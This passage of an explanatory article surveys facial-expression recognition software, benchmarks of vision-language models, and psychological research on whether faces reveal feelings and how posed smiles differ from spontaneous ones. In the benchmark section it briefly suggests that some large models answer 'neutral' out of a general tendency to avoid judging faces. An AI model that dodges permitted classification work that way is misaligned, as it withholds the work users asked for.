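Averaging is also a problem during training, because most video collections have one label per clip. If the label is "fear", the network has to treat the calm frames as examples of fear too. *Text-guided Weakly Supervised Framework for Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (Jung, Kong and Lee, 2025) addresses this with multiple-instance learning, in which only some of a clip's frames need to show the labelled emotion. The network compares each frame with a written description, such as "a smiling mouth, widened eyes", and gives more weight to the frames that match it.

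Liu, Wang and Shen (2025), in *Robust Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, found that their video model also tended to label clips "neutral" when they were hard to judge. They suggest this may be because neutral faces are so common in daily life. So a "neutral" label can mean a calm face, a brief expression that the averaging removed, or a picture the program could not interpret.

A system that accepts video may make little use of movement. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, altered film clips by shuffling the frames, reversing their order or repeating the most expressive one. For three of four publicly available systems, accuracy fell by less than 2.5 percentage points on average. The most accurate of the four, which was right on 76 per cent of the original clips, lost 1.2 points. It evidently relied largely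 on the still pictures in each clip, and little on how the expressions began and faded.

### Valence and arousal

Some programs return two numbers instead of a category. Valence runs from −1 for very unpleasant to +1 for very pleasant, and arousal from −1 for very calm to +1 for very excited. The network's last layer has two outputs and no softmax, because a high value for one doesn't require a low value for the other. For the assistant's clip, such a program might show a dip in valence and a jump in arousal when the fist hits the counter, but an angry reaction could produce much the same result.

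Researchers usually score these programs with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) ÷ (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

Here x is the program's output, y is the human rating, cov is their covariance and var is the variance of each. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 when the two are unrelated. Ordinary correlation is high when the program's line rises and falls at the right moments, but this coefficient is lower if the line is also too high, too low or too flat. Savchenko and Tsypliakova reached 0.510 for valence and 0.615 for arousal after averaging neighbouring frames. A program that used only the sound scored 0.244 for arousal and −0.011 for valence, so it partly tracked how excited people seemed but not whether they seemed pleased.

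Valence and arousal, like emotion categories, need human ratings as ground truth, and those ratings depend on who makes them. Only one annotator labelled each AffectNet picture, so Kim and Wallraven (2021) had 13 people relabel a set of its difficult faces for *Label quality in AffectNet*. The new valence and arousal ratings followed a consistent pattern that differed from the original one, and the category labels shifted markedly towards "neutral" and "happy".

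### Soft labels

Collections with several annotators per face usually keep only the majority label. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, measured how many annotators it takes to make that label stable. Ten people labelled each picture in a collection of internet faces now known as FER+, and the researchers checked how often a smaller group would have produced the same majority label as all ten. Groups of three did so only 46 per cent of the time, groups of five about 67 per cent and groups of seven more than 80 per cent. The pictures are unusually hard to judge because they are greyscale and only 48 pixels square, as *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022) notes.

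A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each emotion, while a hard label records only the most common choice. *Enhancing Ambiguous Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition with Soft Label-based Data Augmentation* (Kawamura, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film clip that six of ten annotators labelled disgust, two neutral, one fear and one anger. The clip's hard label is "disgust", and its soft label is 0.6 for disgust, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 each for fear and anger.

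The cross-entropy formula works for both hard and soft labels, but different predictions give the lowest loss. Suppose a clip's votes split six, two and two, and one network predicts 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 while another predicts 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With the hard label, the first network's loss is 0.02 and the second's is 0.51. With the soft label, the first network's loss is 1.85 and the second's is 0.95, the lowest possible. Training on majority labels therefore pushes a network towards confident predictions even for faces that people disagree on.

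Wang and colleagues found this overconfidence in the four video systems they tested. The systems' confidence scores roughly matched their accuracy on clips where the annotators had agreed, but on the most disputed clips the average gap was 0.28, compared with 0.07 for a system the researchers had trained on the vote counts. Their system can also leave clips unlabelled. It was wrong on about 28 per cent of all clips, but when it skipped the fifth it rated as riskiest, it was wrong on 19 per cent of the rest.

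Collecting ten human votes per face is expensive, but labels from an AI model may not be an adequate substitute. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) cites research in which labels from large language models failed to reproduce the pattern of human disagreement.

### Asking a vision-language model

In a vision-language model, one network converts a picture or video into a form that a large language model can process alongside words. The language model then writes a reply. A user can ask what expression a face shows without anyone first having to train the model on labelled faces.

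To test such models, researchers turn existing face collections into questions. Zhang and colleagues took 11,072 test pictures from four collections, including AffectNet and FER+. For each one, they asked the model to act as an expert and choose the most prominent expression from a list of labels. They provided the list because current models did poorly when they had to come up with their own word. They treated the picture's original label as the correct answer.

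Researchers tested 20 general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash did best, with 61.55 per cent correct. Most models did well on happiness and very badly on contempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 got only about 23 per cent right, mainly because they kept answering "neutral". The researchers attribute this to blurry pictures, but blur can't be the whole explanation, since much smaller models recognised most of the happy faces in the same collections, while GPT-4o recognised almost none. A general tendency to avoid judging people's faces would also fit the results.

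The same team then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on their 359,189 faces, each paired with a question and an answer. Its accuracy rose from 53.78 to 68.84 per cent, well above Gemini's. On AffectNet alone, it reached 48.5 per cent, while OpenFace 3.0, which is more than 200 times smaller, reached 60 per cent with the same eight emotions. The two teams may not have used exactly the same pictures.

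The trained model also explains its answers, for instance by pointing to lowered lip corners, but these explanations may not reflect why it chose a label. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash each picture with the correct label, asked it to reason backwards to a justification, and trained their model on the results. For the dataset in *FEALLM*, GPT-4o similarly received both the emotion and the action units and explained how one led to the other. A model trained on such explanations learns to produce plausible reasons for a label.

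Switching off parts of a model gives better evidence of what its answers depend on. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three models multiple-choice questions about AffectNet faces, shuffling the options so that a preference for "A" would not distort the results. The models scored between 48.6 and 64.0 per cent on five emotions. For each emotion, the researchers then switched off the 0.5 per cent of units most closely associated with it. Google's Gemma-4-12B had an overall accuracy of 60 per cent before the change. Afterwards, its accuracy on the matching emotion averaged 35 per cent, while its accuracy on the others rose slightly. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

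### Reading the answer

A vision-language model's score also depends on how researchers extract the answer. They usually let the model write a reply and have a program search it for a label or a number. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026), Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues compared this method with reading the model's probabilities directly.

One study used a benchmark of 2,500 portraits made by image generators. Four psychology experts rated each portrait on 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (maximal). The people in the portraits don't exist, so the ratings can only describe how a face looks to an observer. The experts often disagreed even about that, so the study's main comparison uses the five emotions they agreed on most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude.

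The benchmark's original test required models to list exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected only three had to add 22 others and lost marks for them. Under that instruction, Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance. With a different prompt that didn't fix the number, it agreed with the experts almost as closely as they agreed with one another.

Hallmen and colleagues instead asked eleven open models one question per emotion: does this face express it? Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. The researchers read those for "yes" and "no" and calculated:

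P(yes) = p("yes") ÷ (p("yes") + p("no"))

This recovers information missing from a written reply. In one case, a model's written list omitted elation, which three of the four experts had seen in the portrait. The portrait's P(yes) for elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than for 84 per cent of the other portraits.

The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points on the scale counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

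| Comparison, five emotions | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.468 |
| Models with an expert, written replies | 0.425 |
| Models with an expert, probabilities | 0.553 |

When their probabilities were used, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. About half of the improvement came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from using a probability instead of the printed answer.

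Exceeding the agreement between two experts is a lower bar than it may seem, because a single expert's ratings are noisy. When the researchers averaged three experts and compared them with the fourth, the experts scored 0.563 and the models 0.543, and only one model was clearly better than the experts. The result also depends on how the researchers converted P(yes), which runs from 0 to 1, into ratings. They ranked the portraits by P(yes) and assigned ratings in the same proportions as the experts had. Without this step, the models averaged only 0.415, below the agreement between two experts. The probabilities ranked the faces well, but converting them into ratings required human ratings of similar faces.

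The benefit was much smaller on photographs of real people. Hallmen and colleagues also tested the models on 2,052 pictures of 171 people posing one of six expressions, and counted the posed expression as the correct answer. Reading the models' probabilities raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on average, though two of the eleven models did worse. When the researchers removed the neutral faces and the "neutral" option, reading probabilities slightly lowered average accuracy. The models had to pick one expression in this test rather than rate how strong it was, so it's still unclear whether the large gain on generated portraits would carry over to ratings of real faces.

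## Does a facial expression show what a person feels?

A facial expression gives some evidence of what a person feels, but seldom enough to identify the emotion. Coherence is psychologists' term for the degree to which a felt emotion and its predicted facial expression occur together. They mostly measure it by comparing the person's expression with what the person reports feeling.

### Scowls in anger and anger in scowlers

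The share of angry people who scowl can differ from the share of scowling people who are angry. In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues call inferring happiness from a smile a reverse inference, and they set four conditions for such inferences. The emotion must regularly produce the expression (reliability), and the expression must seldom occur without the emotion (specificity). Both patterns must hold across different groups of people, and independent evidence must show that the people felt the emotion. For reliability and specificity, they count rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak.

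Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) ÷ [P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) + P(scowl | no anger) × P(no anger)]

P(scowl | anger) is the share of angry people who scowl, where the vertical bar means "given". *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) cites experiments in which at most 35 per cent of angry participants frowned or tightened their eyelids or lips. This is a generous estimate of how many scowled, because any one of those movements counted. In a remark that the Association for Psychological Science reprints, Barrett puts the rate below 30 per cent and adds that people often scowl when they are not angry.

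Suppose a shop films 2,000 customers, 5 per cent of whom are angry, and 5 per cent of the rest scowl for some other reason, such as trying to read small print. Both percentages are assumptions, chosen only to show the arithmetic. Of the 100 angry customers, 35 scowl. Of the 1,900 others, 95 scowl. So 35 of the 130 scowling customers, or 27 per cent, are angry.

A scowl raises the chance that a customer is angry from 5 per cent to 27, but a program that labels every scowl "anger" will still be wrong about nearly three out of four scowls. It will also miss the 65 of the 100 angry customers who don't scowl. The absence of a scowl lowers the chance of anger only from 5 per cent to 3.5.

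The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs. Apart from the 35 per cent for angry people, they are all assumptions.

| Situation | Angry people who scowl | Others who scowl | Customers who are angry | Scowling customers who are angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 35% | 5% | 5% | 27% |
| Angry people scowl twice as often | 70% | 5% | 5% | 42% |
| Other people rarely scowl | 35% | 1% | 5% | 65% |
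| Complaints desk | 35% | 5% | 30% | 75% |
| Everyone scowls equally often | 35% | 35% | 5% | 5% |

Software that treats scowls as a sign of anger would gain less accuracy in its alerts if angry people scowled twice as often than if other people rarely scowled. Its alerts are also right much more often at a complaints desk than at a shop entrance, even if people scowl at the same rates in both places, because more of the customers at the desk are angry. If a company tested the software at the desk and then installed it at the entrance, most of its anger alerts would be false.

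### How often people show the predicted expression

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols combined studies of whether emotions occur together with their predicted facial expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, which Barrett co-wrote, summarises their results from 76 studies and 4,487 people. The average correlation between an emotion and its predicted expression was 0.31, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In studies that counted how often people showed the expression during the emotion, the average was 22 per cent, which is near the bottom of the range for weak evidence by the cut-offs in Barrett and colleagues' review.

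The averages hide differences between emotions. According to Tcherkassof and Dupré's survey of the laboratory research, amusement is fairly strongly linked to smiling, but other pleasant feelings are not. Few people who relived a sad experience showed any part of the prototypical sad expression.

Surprise is an especially good test because people have little reason to hide it. In one experiment, Schützwohl and Reisenzein secretly turned the corridor outside their laboratory into a room with green walls and a red office chair. Only 5 per cent of the participants who stepped out expecting the corridor showed the complete expression of surprise, with wide eyes, raised eyebrows and an open mouth. Another 17 per cent showed the eyes and eyebrows without the mouth. The participants believed they had shown more surprise than they had. People can't see their own faces at such moments, so this error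 may contribute to their confidence that feelings show on the face.

In one experiment, people with a phobia of spiders faced a live tarantula, and about a third of them showed some components of the typical fear expression, such as wide eyes or raised and knitted brows. Emotions evoked in the laboratory by films or memories may be too mild to move the face, but mild emotion is a less convincing explanation for the missing expressions in this experiment.

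Witkower and colleagues replied to the meta-analysis that emotions do reliably occur with their predicted facial signals. The dispute is partly about the word "reliably". A correlation of 0.31 across thousands of people is very unlikely to be due to chance, and plenty of accepted findings in psychology are no stronger. The result favours Witkower and colleagues on whether evolution or culture has tied certain expressions to certain feelings at all. It doesn't follow that anyone can tell what a person feels from their face. In the opening shop example, the correlation between anger and scowling is about 0.27, close to the meta-analysis's average, and most of the scowling customers are not angry. At the complaints desk, the correlation is about 0.40, and three-quarters of the scowling customers are angry.

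Researchers also have less evidence on this question than the size of the field suggests, because they have mostly studied how people read faces. *From seeing to showing*, a review of neuroscience research, classified 361 articles on emotional facial expressions and found that most dealt only with perception.

### Guessing feelings from hidden-camera recordings

To test whether people's feelings can be inferred from their faces, Tcherkassof and Dupré compared people's own reports of their emotions with the emotions that observers and software identified in their faces. They used recordings of 358 people who thought they were taking part in a study of an "ergonomic visual task". Each sat alone and did one of 11 tasks, such as watching television commercials or trying out faulty software, while a hidden camera filmed their face. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they had felt each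 of 12 emotions, from 0 to 5.

The researchers then showed 232 of the videos to 1,383 students, about 29 for each video. The students marked the moments that seemed emotional and chose a label for each one. Affdex, a commercial program, processed the same videos. To compare the three sources, the researchers assigned each video one label per source, chosen from anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Many people had given two or more of these emotions the same top rating, which left about 145 videos to compare.

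The students' label matched the person's report for 43 per cent of the videos, and the software's label matched it for 30 per cent. Judges in other research average about 65 per cent, mostly on posed faces. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance, was 0.19 for the students and 0.07 for the software.

| Emotion reported | Videos | Share students recognised | Students' labels that were right | Share software recognised | Software's labels that were right |
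|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 72 | 49% | 69% | 44% | 62% |
| Surprise | 43 | 44% | 37% | 19% | 36% |
| Sadness | 12–13 | 8% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Anger | 7 | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Fear | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disgust | 4 | 100% | 33% | 25% | 2% |

The students recognised all four people who reported disgust, but they also saw disgust in eight people who reported something else. Two-thirds of their disgust labels were therefore wrong, even though the recognition rate alone would make disgust look like the easiest emotion to read. The software labelled 41 videos "disgust" and was right about one.

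Half the people reported happiness, so a program that ignored the videos and always answered "happiness" would have scored 50 per cent, better than either the students or Affdex. The faces still gave the students some information, because when they called someone happy, the person had reported happiness 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the whole group.

The rows for anger, fear and disgust contain too few videos to support firm conclusions about those emotions. Using one label for a whole video is also crude. The longest recording lasted almost 25 minutes, and a person could have shown exactly the predicted expression for a few seconds of it. In 1994, Rosenberg and Ekman had people watch emotional films and report their feelings moment by moment, and found that facial expressions closely matched the reports. Researchers who ask for one rating at the end may therefore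 underestimate how closely expressions match feelings.

Affdex is also an old program, which used hand-designed measurements of the face instead of a deep neural network. A newer program might beat the students, but it would still have nothing to detect in the people who felt an emotion without moving their faces.

### What the face does when nobody is watching

Basic emotion theory, the theory of constructed emotion and behavioural ecology give different explanations for why facial expressions are only loosely connected to feelings. They disagree most clearly about the expressions people make when they are alone.

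In basic emotion theory, an emotion automatically triggers its expression unless display rules interfere. A person who is alone has little reason to follow those rules, so the expression should appear most clearly in private.

Behavioural ecologists expect a person's face to be fairly still in private, however strong the feeling. They see a smile as an invitation and a scowl as a warning, so neither is of much use when nobody else is there. Fridlund allows for an exception when people imagine company, as someone might while rehearsing an argument alone.

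According to the theory of constructed emotion, emotions have no standard facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues point out that scowling may help someone overcome an obstacle in one angry episode, while smiling or laughing may help in another. On this view, being alone may change what the face does, as other features of the situation can, but it shouldn't bring out a typical angry face.

The best-known field observations concern smiling. Kraut and Johnston watched players at a bowling alley in 1979 and found that they rarely smiled while facing the pins, even after a good score, but often smiled when they turned to their friends. Later researchers saw the same in bowlers after a strike and in football fans after a goal. Gold medallists at Olympic medal ceremonies were presumably happy throughout. They smiled when dealing with other people, but seldom or never while they waited behind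 the podium or watched the flags, and some looked sad or wept.

These observations fit behavioural ecology well, although the medallists show that an audience alone isn't enough to produce a smile. Their smiles depended on whether they were interacting with someone, and they stopped smiling even though thousands of people were watching. The observations are harder to explain with basic emotion theory, because no obvious rule forbids a bowler to smile at the pins. But they concern happiness, and nobody has comparable field evidence for every other emotion. The people in Tcherkassof and Dupré's recordings were also alone, and the weak coherence there counts against basic emotion theory's prediction that privacy makes expressions clear. That result doesn't help to choose between the other two theories, because both predict it.

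Each theory can also accommodate results that seem to count against it. Supporters of basic emotion theory can attribute a missing expression to a display rule that the person follows out of habit. Behavioural ecologists can suggest that a person who smiles alone is imagining a companion. The theory of constructed emotion predicts variation, so it fits almost any result except a strong and consistent pattern. Researchers can test these explanations only if they specify beforehand which rule, companion or situation should make a difference.

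Infants haven't learned display rules, so researchers can study their expressions without that complication. Bennett and colleagues filmed four-month-olds while adults tickled them, held their arms, gave them something sour, surprised them with a jack-in-the-box or approached in a mask. The babies made a variety of faces in each situation, and the researchers found no distinct expressions for anger, fear or sadness. Supporters of basic emotions can cite other findings, such as newborns gaping at bitter tastes (reviewed in van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025, *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*). But babies can't report what they feel, so when one smiles at a masked stranger, researchers can't tell whether the baby is unafraid or is afraid without showing it.

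### Actors, scenarios and the words for emotions

The study of actors that Barrett co-wrote looked for variation within each emotion. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* reports that the researchers used 604 photographs from two books in which famous actors performed detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his motorcycle. The scenarios contained no emotion words, so they included no instructions such as "look angry".

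One group of 839 volunteers rated the written scenarios that the actors had posed for on 13 emotions, and three experts coded the actors' facial movements using the Facial Action Coding System (FACS). The actors used many different facial movements for scenarios that evoked the same emotion, and similar movements for scenarios that evoked different ones. Two more groups then rated the faces, either alone or with their scenarios. Ratings of a face alone often differed from ratings of the same face with its scenario, and the combined ratings depended mostly on the scenario.

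The study weakens the idea that skilled people who want to convey anger all make the same face. But the photographs are posed, so they can't show how often real anger produces a scowl. The photographer was also choosing pictures for a book, and so had a reason to prefer varied expressions over 30 identical scowls.

Other evidence for constructed emotion comes from Gendron and colleagues, who asked participants in the United States and Himba participants from remote parts of Namibia to sort photographs of faces without a list of emotion words. The Americans' piles matched the standard emotion categories better than the Himba participants' piles did. Himba participants more often described what the person was doing, such as looking or smelling. This is evidence that observers bring their own categories to a face, but it doesn't show how Himba people's faces move when they are angry.

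Words may also matter less than the theory suggests. Van Heijst and colleagues cite an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Giving them the names as feedback didn't help them learn.

### Attempts to reconcile the theories

Van Heijst and colleagues think the two main theories explain different things. On their account, basic emotion theory explains emotion, the body's evolved response to a threat or an opportunity, while constructed emotion theory explains feeling, the conscious experience. A person could then have a fear response with inherited features and experience it in a way that depends on her culture and past.

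Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected the proposal and described the two approaches as irreconcilable. *Beyond Right and Wrong Fostering Connection in Emotion Theory Debates* (2025) answered that asking which camp is right gets in the way of useful collaboration. Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What’s Real?*, explained why more data might not end the argument. One side takes "anger" to name a natural type whose members are strongly alike, and treats variation as noise. The other tries to explain the variation, because it takes "anger" to name a varied population. Both can therefore interpret a 35 per cent rate of scowling as consistent with their own theory.

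The two sides of this debate are closer than they seem on reading emotions from faces, and both rule out treating a scowl as proof of anger. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. Keltner and Cordaro, who work in the tradition of basic emotion theory, wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one to one with every experience of an emotion.

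### Similar faces on similar occasions

The strongest evidence for regularity comes from researchers who replaced the six traditional emotions with a longer and less tidy list. In *Semantic Space Theory*, Cowen and Keltner (2021) propose that scientists use data to determine how many kinds of emotional response there are and whether these have sharp boundaries or blend into one another.

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, published in *Nature* in 2021, Cowen and colleagues applied machine learning to 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries, far more people and places than a laboratory could observe. One neural network rated the faces for 16 kinds of expression, and other software identified the context, such as a wedding or a sports event. The researchers calculated which expressions were unusually common in which contexts. About 70 per cent of this pattern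 was the same across 12 regions of the world, which would be unlikely if facial expressions were a purely local code.

Lindquist (2022) places the study on the side of the debate that explains emotions by a shared biological inheritance. However, the study's result does not directly show what people felt. The network had learned from human raters' labels, so when it detected "triumph", it was predicting that such raters would give the face that label. Nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. An unhappy guest who smiled at a wedding would count as a joyful face on a joyful occasion.

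The study also measured whether an expression was more common in one context than in others, not how often it occurred there. If people smiled in 10 per cent of wedding scenes and 2 per cent of other scenes, the association would be strong even though most wedding scenes had no smiling. People also choose what to upload, and they may prefer moments when everyone's expression suits the occasion. Behavioural ecologists could accept the whole result, since weddings everywhere are social occasions at which smiling has similar uses.

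*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* answers the main criticism, because its participants did report their feelings. Cowen and colleagues collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan. The self-reports varied along 21 dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. Many movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries but accompanied similar experiences. Someone who learned to read faces in one country would therefore need to adjust for how strongly people in another express themselves.

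This is good evidence that faces carry more information than six prototypes can capture. But it describes patterns across many reactions, and the researchers report "massive individual differences" in experience. With 45,231 reactions, even a weak relationship between a movement and a feeling will stand out from chance, an advantage that a program doesn't have when it must judge one customer from one reaction.

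### Whether machine learning can settle the dispute

Barrett and colleagues returned to these studies in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, and argued that users of machine learning had reproduced their own assumptions about emotion instead of testing them. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) uses the Mona Lisa to illustrate the problem. In 2005, software rated her expression as 83 per cent happy, 9 per cent disgusted, 6 per cent fearful and 2 per cent angry. The figures add up to 100, so the program assigned the whole expression to emotions on its list.

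The same limit applies to supervised learning generally, because the program learns to copy categories that researchers chose beforehand. Its success shows that those categories can be learned. But a program could also learn to sort novels by the colour of their covers, and that wouldn't show that colour is a meaningful way to classify literature. High accuracy on six emotion labels is similarly weak evidence that emotions come in six kinds, or that each kind has its own facial expression.

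*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025), by Westlin, Barrett and colleagues, tested the argument on brain scans. An earlier team had matched patterns of brain activity to 34 emotion categories. Westlin and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that assumed less about how the patterns were organised, and found large differences between individuals instead of the original matches. The choice of analysis can therefore decide the conclusion, but the earlier analysis may still be right, because a method with fewer assumptions can miss a real but faint pattern. Because the study concerns brain activity, it supports a claim about faces only indirectly.

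The criticism also applies less to some studies than to others. It applies fully to a program that learns observers' labels and then scores well at predicting more of them. It applies less to Cowen and colleagues' work with self-reports, because participants' accounts of their feelings came from a different source than the measurements of their faces, and the two could have turned out to be unrelated. The researchers' assumptions could still have shaped which feelings participants reported, since participants had to use emotion words, but it is hard to see how those assumptions could have created the connection between the reports and the facial measurements.

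The shop example is missing two figures that more powerful software won't provide: how often people in a given place are angry, and how often they scowl when they are not. To estimate these, researchers would have to film the same people through ordinary days and ask them repeatedly what they felt, including when nothing much was happening.

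## How do posed and induced expressions differ from spontaneous ones?

Posed smiles usually appear faster and end sooner than spontaneous ones. Posed expressions in general look more alike from person to person, and observers can more easily name the emotion they are supposed to show. These are average differences, and no measurement so far separates every posed expression from every spontaneous one. Most of the detailed timings come from smiles, and the "spontaneous" smiles were often induced by a funny film in a laboratory.

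### Two routes from the brain to the face

One explanation for the differences is that signals for voluntary and emotional movements take different routes to the facial nucleus, a cluster of nerve cells on each side of the brainstem that drives the muscles of expression. Voluntary movements begin mainly in the motor and premotor cortex, on the outer side of the brain. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* traces the signals for emotional movements to deeper structures, such as the amygdala and hypothalamus, and to the cingulate motor cortex, on the inner surface where the two halves of the brain meet.

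Neurologists inferred the two routes from patients who had lost one of them. After a stroke in the outer motor areas, a patient may be unable to smile evenly on request but still smile normally at a joke. *Emotional facial palsy* (Miele, Lavorgna and colleagues, 2022) reviews the opposite condition, in which patients can smile evenly on request but one side of the face is weak when something amuses them. Damage to the cingulate cortex, the thalamus or the inner part of the temporal lobe can cause it. To test for it, a doctor asks the patient to raise the eyebrows, show the teeth and puff out the cheeks, and then tells funny stories.

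The fibres for voluntary and emotional movement seem to stay separate for much of the way down. Miele and colleagues conclude that in the upper brainstem the voluntary fibres run nearer the front and the emotional ones nearer the back, so a small injury can damage one set and spare the other.

These patients show that a person can lose one kind of smile and keep the other. But involuntary expressions don't always reflect felt emotion. Ross (2021), in *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors*, describes patients with brain damage who laugh or cry at trivial events. They can't control these displays, which look real, but most report no matching emotion.

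Researchers disagree about how separate the routes are. *Spontaneous Facial Expressions and Micro-expressions Coding* calls them entirely independent until they reach the facial nucleus, and suggests this may be why people can't produce a true emotional expression at will. Recordings from monkeys suggest much more overlap. Ianni, Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Facial gestures are enacted through a cortical hierarchy*, recorded from four areas of the cortex in macaques, including the cingulate and outer motor areas, while the animals made threats (staring and baring their teeth), smacked their lips (a friendlier signal) or chewed. All four areas took part in all three movements, and the researchers could predict the movement from activity in any one of them. The areas differed mainly in tempo, with activity changing from moment to moment in the outer motor cortex and more slowly in the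 cingulate cortex.

In a related experiment, Vázquez, Ianni and colleagues (2025) applied small electrical pulses to one area and detected responses in the others (*Neural Synchrony Links Sensorimotor Cortices in a Network for Facial Motor Control*). The inner and outer areas can therefore influence each other before any signal leaves the cortex.

The monkey experiments and the evidence from strokes both fit a system with partly separate routes and many connections between them. Brain areas can be active during a movement without being essential to it, so recordings of activity don't show which areas the movement depends on, as injuries do. Chewing is also a poor stand-in for a posed smile, because the monkeys weren't faking an expression. Dawel and colleagues think that most people's expressions combine voluntary and involuntary control, and that a "pure" display of emotion is rare. If so,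 the two routes are unlikely to produce two clearly different kinds of smile in healthy people.

### Which action units appear

Namba and colleagues (2017) found that posed expressions tend to contain different combinations of action units from spontaneous ones. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this research as showing that posed faces stay closer to the prototypes and vary less than naturally occurring ones, which involve a wider range of movements.

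Some of this difference comes from the way researchers make posed pictures. If they tell people to wrinkle the nose and part the lips, the photographs will match the prototype for disgust because the instructions describe it. Even when researchers only ask people to "look disgusted", people may aim for a face that others will recognise. Neither kind of picture shows how often people wrinkle their noses when they feel disgusted.

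Some psychologists have proposed that certain "reliable muscles" are so hard to move at will that their movement shows the emotion is real. *Expression Authenticity*, a discussion of genuine and deliberate displays, finds no strong support for this idea in laboratory or naturalistic research.

### Speed, duration, size and symmetry

The difference has been measured best for smiles. In *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a collection of 1,240 videos of 400 people aged 8 to 76. To induce smiles, the collection's makers showed people short, funny videos for about five minutes. To get posed smiles, they showed each person an example and asked for a smile of enjoyment that looked as realistic as possible.

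Guo and colleagues tracked the corners of the lips with an earlier version of OpenFace and divided each smile into three phases. The lip corners move outwards and up during the onset, stay near their furthest point at the apex, and return during the offset. The table gives averages, based on three-dimensional tracking, for the 297 people who had usable smiles of both kinds.

| Measurement | Induced smiles | Posed smiles |
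|---|---|---|
| Length of onset | 0.93 s | 0.57 s |
| Length of apex | 2.97 s | 1.84 s |
| Length of offset | 1.10 s | 0.68 s |
| Total length | 5.00 s | 3.09 s |
| Speed of onset (distance units per second) | 13.63 | 23.73 |
| Furthest movement (distance units) | 12.19 | 12.97 |
| Peaks per second | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Variation during the apex | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Delay between the two lip corners | 0.076 s | 0.045 s |

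Posed and spontaneous expressions differ most clearly in speed and total length. Posed smiles began 74 per cent faster than spontaneous ones, which agrees with Cohn and Schmidt (2004) and a larger comparison by Schmidt and colleagues (2006). A plausible reason is that a person asked to smile moves straight to the full smile, while amusement builds up.

The difference in length is harder to interpret. Someone watching a comedy clip has a reason to keep smiling as long as the clip stays funny, but someone asked to pose a smile has finished the task once they have smiled. An instruction such as "smile until I tell you to stop" would presumably produce longer posed smiles. Schmidt and colleagues also found a longer offset in posed smiles, the opposite of the result in the table.

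The durations of posed and induced smiles also overlap a lot. The standard deviation for the total length of induced smiles was 1.98 seconds, so a person one standard deviation below the average smiled for about 3.0 seconds, as long as the average posed smile. Times also differ between laboratories. Earlier researchers measured average onsets of 0.50 to 0.67 seconds in spontaneous smiles, a range that includes the 0.57 seconds for posed smiles in the table. A rule that classified every smile with an onset shorter than 0.7 seconds as posed would therefore misclassify many of the spontaneous smiles in the earlier research.

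Posed smiles are as large as spontaneous ones or slightly larger, though people often expect real smiles to be bigger. Guo and colleagues found that the lip corners moved 6 per cent further in posed smiles when measured in three dimensions, and about equally far when measured in two. Schmidt and colleagues also found larger movements in posed smiles. According to *Expression Authenticity*, intensity depends more on how researchers obtained an expression than on whether the person felt the emotion. Someone asked for a "realistic smile of enjoyment", for example, may well exaggerate.

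Whether spontaneous smiles count as smoother than posed ones depends on how researchers measure smoothness. Hess and Kleck counted how often an expression rose and fell, and found that spontaneous expressions were more regular. Guo and colleagues likewise found slightly fewer peaks per second in induced smiles than in posed ones. But the induced smiles lasted longer, so multiplying the averages gives about 3.9 peaks per induced smile and 2.7 per posed one. The strength of the induced smiles also varied more during the apex.

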